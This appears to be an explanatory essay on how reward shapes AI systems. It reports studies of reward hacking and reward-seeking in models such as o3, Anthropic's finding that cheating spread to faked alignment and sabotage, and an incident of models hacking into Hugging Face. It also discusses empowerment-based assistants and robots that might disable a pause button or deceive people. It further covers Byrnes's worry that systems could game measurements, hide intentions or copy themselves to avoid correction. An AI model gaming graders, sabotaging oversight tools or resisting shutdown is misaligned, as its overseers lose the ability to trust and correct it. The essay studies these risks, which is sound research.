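Unlike the learner in the coin game, language models have read about graders, tests and reinforcement learning. Working out what the grader will accept could help with thousands of unrelated tasks, whereas a habit like running to the right helps with only one. If such reasoning often leads to high reward, training will strengthen it. Under Turner's argument, this is possible but not inevitable.

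Turner returned to the subject in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. One reader replied that they doubted o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thought it was determined to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of coding. But the reader expected that if the trend from GPT-3 to o3 continued, reinforcement learning would make sufficiently capable models at least partly "fitness-seekers", which would be dangerous for much the same reasons as pure reward-seeking.

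This debate often gets tangled because cheating and wanting reward are easy to confuse. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking, which is unintended behaviour that earns high reward, from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on it. Either can occur without the other:

| | Model doesn't think about reward | Model reasons about reward |
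|---|---|---|
| **Intended behaviour** | It solves a programming task as asked | It considers faking the tests, expects a grader to notice, and solves the task properly |
| **Unintended behaviour** | A boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect points | It decides that faking the tests will score higher, and fakes them |

The case in the top right cell is the hardest to detect, because the model behaves exactly as its developers want as long as it predicts that someone will check.

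### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI found a way to tell the two models in the top row apart. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed. Simply putting a claim about the grader in the prompt is unreliable, because models can be suspicious of what they read there. The researchers used fine-tuning on synthetic documents instead:

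1. They wrote papers, news articles and textbook passages describing a grader that rewards some feature f and another authority, such as the developer, that wants the opposite. A second set of documents reversed the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often their output had the feature.

The result is the

grader gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f − rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite

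The gap is 100 points for a model that always obeys the grader, −100 for one that always obeys the other authority, and zero for one that ignores both.

The second authority helps rule out explanations other than the model favoring the grader. If a model only learned that graders like a certain coding style, it might adopt that style because it predicted that users would like it too, or because the documents had made the style more salient. When the grader and the second authority have conflicting preferences, the model has to choose between them.

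*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the results for several checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
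|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The third column shows how a safety test can mislead. When the late checkpoint believed that its grader valued honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early checkpoint did. A developer who tested the model only in that condition would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy.

During training, the gap also grew on neutral matters of coding style. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, stayed comparatively flat and close to zero, so the model had not become more obedient in general. In another example, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data revealed a "grader" that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

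Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose dispositions they already knew. One was a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The researchers also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each model sided with the party it had learned to flatter.

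The measurement shows that beliefs about the grader cause changes in behaviour, but not why. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both motives in their definition. A more mundane possibility is that long training on graded tasks teaches a model to treat the grader's criteria as the definition of the task. That would still be dangerous when the criteria are wrong, but it is quite different from wanting a higher score. None of these tests let the model set its own reward, so they can't show whether o3 would have wireheaded.

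### A null result on Olmo 3

The o3 result comes from a single company's training run, which outsiders can't repeat. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the Apollo and OpenAI method to these versions and did not replicate the effect.

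Verifiable reward therefore does not automatically produce reward-seeking. This is roughly what we would expect from Turner's argument, since the outcome depends on which reasoning happens to earn reward in training. It is also compatible with the finding about o3. The gap there grew during training, so a model with less reinforcement learning may never train long enough for it to appear. Olmo's training tasks may also have offered few opportunities to gain by thinking about the grader. Comparing models trained for different lengths of time, on tasks that are easier or harder to cheat, would help distinguish these explanations.

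Two days after the Olmo result appeared, Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Olmo 3 is at least one exception, so the claim is too broad unless it refers only to the leading models. Højmark and colleagues cite some further evidence for those models from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though a model can notice a grader without obeying it.

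Meinke also points to an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so Meinke concludes that the models generally pursue reward and were doing so in a new situation. But a strong habit of finishing tasks by any means might have led to the same behaviour. An experiment that changes a model's beliefs is therefore more informative than an incident like this one.

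If a model seeks reward, that tendency may be difficult to train out. A model that shares its developers' aims and one that seeks reward can behave identically when graded, so punishing misconduct may only teach the reward-seeking model more about what graders punish. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists as an open question whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. The strongest argument that they are concerns a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the earlier question of why a trait spreads during training, with a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make it more common.

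### When cheating spreads

Reward can also shape a model's wider character without the model seeking reward in general. In an experiment reported in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic first taught a model some ways of cheating on programming tests, through either synthetic documents or the prompt. One way was to end the program with a code that signals success before any test could fail. They then trained the model on real programming environments that Anthropic had used for its own models, and it learned to cheat.

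At the same point in training, the model began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. It faked agreement with its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct continued when it worked as an agent.

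When trained with a prompt stating that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. It received reward for the same tricks with or without that prompt, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Training probably strengthened whatever understanding of the situation led to the cheating, which fits Turner's account of how reward works. A model that treated the trick as breaking the rules would become more of a rule-breaker, while one that treated it as permitted would learn little more than the trick.

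*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that cheating similarly spread to wider misconduct in open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Misconduct was more common in a version of training where the model reasoned about the hack than in one that added a penalty. We would expect this if the reasoning matters, although the penalty itself may explain some of the difference.

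## Can built-in drives stand in for human feedback?

Rewarding a system for novelty, confidence or the high grades it gives itself provides no reason for it to be useful to anyone. Designers could instead build in a drive to help other people, such as a reward for increasing what a person is able to do. The system would compute this reward from its own model of the situation, so nobody would have to rate its work or explain what they want. This works only where giving a person more options tends to give them what they want.

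### Moving the blocks

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, called their version "assistance via empowerment". Empowerment usually measures the learner's own control over what happens later. Here the helper is rewarded for somebody else's:

helper's reward = general task reward + c × the person's empowerment

Most earlier helpers inferred the person's goal from their behaviour and then worked towards it. To compare this approach with one based on empowerment, Du and colleagues placed a simulated person in a grid, surrounded by four blocks too heavy for the person to move. The helper could move the blocks but could not see the goal. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

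| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

A helper that guessed the wrong goal sometimes pushed a block onto the real one. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no new evidence, so the run timed out. The empowerment helper was slower but never got stuck like this.

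Du and colleagues also tested people on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. A "copilot" network that was not given the site's location adjusted the player's controls. Twenty participants landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one whose reward included a rough estimate of empowerment. The second copilot had learned to steady the craft. But both copilots also received reward for successful landings, so the drive supplemented an outside reward rather than replacing it. When the researchers set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have limited where the craft could go next.

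### Counting the choices people make

Du and colleagues' estimate becomes unreliable in complicated settings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with "effective empowerment", which measures the influence of the actions a person actually takes. Their helper learns to predict future states with and without knowing the person's latest action, and its reward is the difference:

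reward = log P(future | present, person's action) − log P(future | present)

If the soup has a 0.2 probability of being finished, and the person raises this to 0.8 by adding an onion, the helper's reward is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, a helper trained with this reward scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for a helper that acted at random and 39 for one that inferred the person's reward. In these tests, a program trained to imitate human players took the person's place.

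Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for the person. They assume that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, so the guarantee applies only to an average over all conceivable goals, most of which nobody has.

Because effective empowerment measures actual behaviour, it can fall even when a person is just as free as before. In the earlier example of four doors, a person who uses each door equally often has 2 bits of both ordinary and effective empowerment. If they choose the kitchen door 97% of the time and each other door 1% of the time, their effective empowerment falls to 0.24 bits.

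### A coding assistant that stops early

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, made use of this link between predictability and low empowerment. Much of programming is routine, and they reasoned that an assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. Their method, Empower, prepares training examples as follows:

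1. It cuts an existing program at a random point.
2. A language model estimates the probability of each following token.
3. The method keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. The assistant trains to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The assistant learns by imitating the selected text, without a reward. The selection relies on a model's confidence about what someone will type next, which is a more modest use of confidence than treating it as evidence that an answer is right.

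Eighteen people tried the Empower assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, and 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. The test problems came from programming competitions, and ordinary software may be harder to predict.

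Ellis and colleagues describe the method as needing no human feedback, but they chose the threshold for this study after a pilot in which people tended to prefer it. Human preferences therefore determined how much the assistant should do.

They also suggest that future agents could take predictable actions on a person's behalf. This is riskier than finishing a line of code. A patient who agrees to 97% of a doctor's recommendations is very predictable but would still want to be asked about each one.

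### Fewer options by choice

People often give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. A helper that maximised their options would have a reason to obstruct them. People also give up options when they sign a lease, marry or promise to keep a secret. In each case, the person values one outcome more than the freedom to choose among many, and a measure that ignores their goals can't reflect that preference.

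One person's options can also come at another's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves the rest of the team less able to organise their own work. They measure the harm to a bystander as

loss = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

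where the reference might be an assistant that acts at random. In their test suite, a user and a bystander move around a grid while an assistant shifts boxes to empower the user alone. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions.

Yang and colleagues prove that such a loss must occur if the assistant makes harmful trade-offs often enough. Suppose it makes ten more of them than the reference assistant would, each taking at least 0.2 bits from the bystander. If everything else it does gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, and the experiments are more informative. With the same layouts, the rate of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The simulated bystanders never adapted, but real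 colleagues probably would, for example by booking rooms earlier.

### A measure of everyone's power

If empowering one person can harm others, the obvious repair is to count everybody. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a reward that does this. They begin with a list of goals a person might have, and estimate the probability p that the person would achieve each one if they tried:

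one person's power = log₂ (sum of p² over all possible goals)

Squaring the probabilities favours options that people can rely on. A choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes at 50% each, gives log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

They then combine people's power so that gains to the strong cannot make up for stripping the weak:

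combined score = −(sum of 2^(−power) over all people)

If two people each have two certain options, the score is −(½ + ½) = −1. Taking one option from the first person and giving the second 1,022 more would raise their total power from 2 bits to 10, but lower the score to −(1 + 1/1,024), or about −1.001. No gain to the second person can justify leaving the first with only one option. The robot's full objective also covers the future, and penalises trading power at one time for power at another.

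The measure allows for human error as well. In the model of choice that Heitzig and Potham use, a person facing k options picks the intended one with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably they choose. With β = 2, the robot would offer six options, from which the person would get the one they wanted about 60% of the time. With only two options, they would get it 88% of the time, but the formula gives the six-option menu 1.1 bits of power and the shorter one 0.6. Many people would surely prefer the shorter menu.

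Another problem with counting goals is that the measure gives them all equal weight. If each outcome is one goal, a free choice among ten wallpapers scores 3.3 bits, while the choice of whether to have an operation scores 1 bit. The measure can therefore reflect what matters to people only through which goals are listed. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw this list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. The list would then still rely on evidence from people, though not on their ratings.

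They work out how the robot would behave in several simple situations. It would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, but would eventually obey, since refusing would remove the option. Presumably it would treat the couple who want a child in the same way, which is better than obstructing them. Some of the other predictions are worrying:

- It would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because a destroyed robot cannot help anyone.
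- If it judged itself very empowering, it might disable the pause button too.
- It might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them achieve more goals.

The pause button is meant for cases where the robot's judgement is wrong, so a robot that relies on that judgement to disable the button removes the protection when people most need it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge these effects but are unsure whether to call them undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase total human power. The researchers also call for independent attempts to break the approach.

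In the only experiment, which was small, a robot was placed in a grid with one person behind a locked door. In all five runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. Because only one person was present, the experiment could not test the rule for sharing power.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the formulas a firmer basis by deriving much of their form from explicit conditions. One condition is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the score. The paper is theoretical and leaves larger tests to a companion paper. Its conditions are moral judgements, which designers would make once on behalf of everyone the system affects. In that respect the drive resembles the written principles of Constitutional AI, although it applies the judgements through a formula rather than a language model.

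### Rewarding influence over others

Jaques and colleagues tried a different social drive in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each learner in a group receives extra reward for affecting what the others do. It uses a model of the other learners to predict how they would have acted if it had done something else, and the reward grows with the difference between that prediction and how they respond to its actual action. For example, if another player goes left 50% of the time on average, but 90% of the time after the learner signals left, the shift counts as 0.53 bits of influence.

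Jaques and colleagues tested this in games where individual and group interests conflict. Groups with the influence reward earned more in total than groups of strong standard learners, which often failed to learn at all. In another experiment, the reward led learners to use a communication channel.

Rewarding influence helped in these games because the learners needed to coordinate. But a threat can earn this reward as well as a useful signal can, since both change what the other player does. A system rewarded for influencing people could earn reward by informing them, but also by frightening or deceiving them.

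### Reward from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also want systems to need far fewer human ratings, but they want systems to learn from the results of their actions instead of from a built-in social drive. They argue that a rater usually judges a plan before anyone has tried it, so a system can't discover strategies that raters fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, such as a patient's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. A person's report that a cake tasted good also counts, because that person has eaten it.

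No single measurement covers everything users want, so Silver and Sutton propose two levels of learning. A network selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal, and the system trains on the result. For "improve my fitness", this might be

reward = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × steps

Users then report how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the weights. This resembles the optimal reward problem, with user satisfaction as the designer's score. Human feedback still determines what the system should aim for, but a small amount could guide a lot of learning.

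Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in having a network that can change a system's reward. If a system told to make paperclips began to cause concern, the network could change the reward before making paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future AI may learn mainly from experience, but argues that this plan would produce a system indifferent to whether people live or die. Byrnes, who works on the safety of such systems, first argues that a system could raise the measurements used as its reward in ways the user would not want. A fitness system could increase the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward includes user satisfaction,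 the system could pressure the user into reporting it.

Byrnes thinks adjusting the weights would not help if every available combination of measurements rewards something dangerous. Adjustment also works only if the system accepts it. Developers now correct a misbehaving system by switching it off, changing the reward and training it again. A system that plans well enough would foresee this and could hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere before any penalty arrived.

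These examples describe what would earn the most reward, so Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target applies to them. Training may never lead a system to try the paint shaker. But Byrnes has in mind systems that keep learning and search for unconventional plans, which makes them much more likely to find such tricks than a model that only answers questions. Still, nobody has built such a system, so near-certainty that any of them would be secretly callous seems too strong.

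In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives another reason to expect these failures: programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. Code can call a language model to apply written criteria, as Constitutional AI does, which weakens the contrast. Byrnes answers that a reward with a learned component would still be gamed, only in a different way. Zhou's experiments, in which a model learned to write wrong answers that judges accepted, support this.

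Byrnes expects ordinary corrections to work for a while. In a reply to a comment on the 2025 post, Byrnes called o3's dishonesty a minor training problem that companies would soon fix without new ideas. That prediction now looks optimistic, since Meinke described models in 2026 as "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

### What human social drives would have to supply

Byrnes argues that most people don't treat each other this way because human brains also learn from reward, and part of this reward is social. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to do as others do, especially if they admire Ahmed, because fitting in is rewarding in itself. A learner without such drives would learn only how to get ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's feelings would not make it care about them, just as a hunter can predict an animal's fear and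 still shoot it.

Byrnes makes an exception for the language models of 2025, which learn much of their behaviour directly from human writing. Their apparent kindness is some evidence of real kindness, though the evidence weakens as reinforcement learning shapes more of what they do.

The comparison with the brain suggests that a suitable built-in drive is possible, but it doesn't show how to build one. Byrnes says nobody knows how the social part of the brain's reward works, but suspects it responds to a person's thoughts as well as their actions. If so, designers who wanted to copy it would have to specify which thoughts earn reward and find a reliable way to detect them in a network.

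Designers would also have to decide whom the system should care about, because human drives have often failed to make people care about outsiders. Byrnes compares an uncaring AI to the Europeans who killed and enslaved Native Americans and took their property. Those Europeans had ordinary human social drives, and many were presumably kind to their own families.
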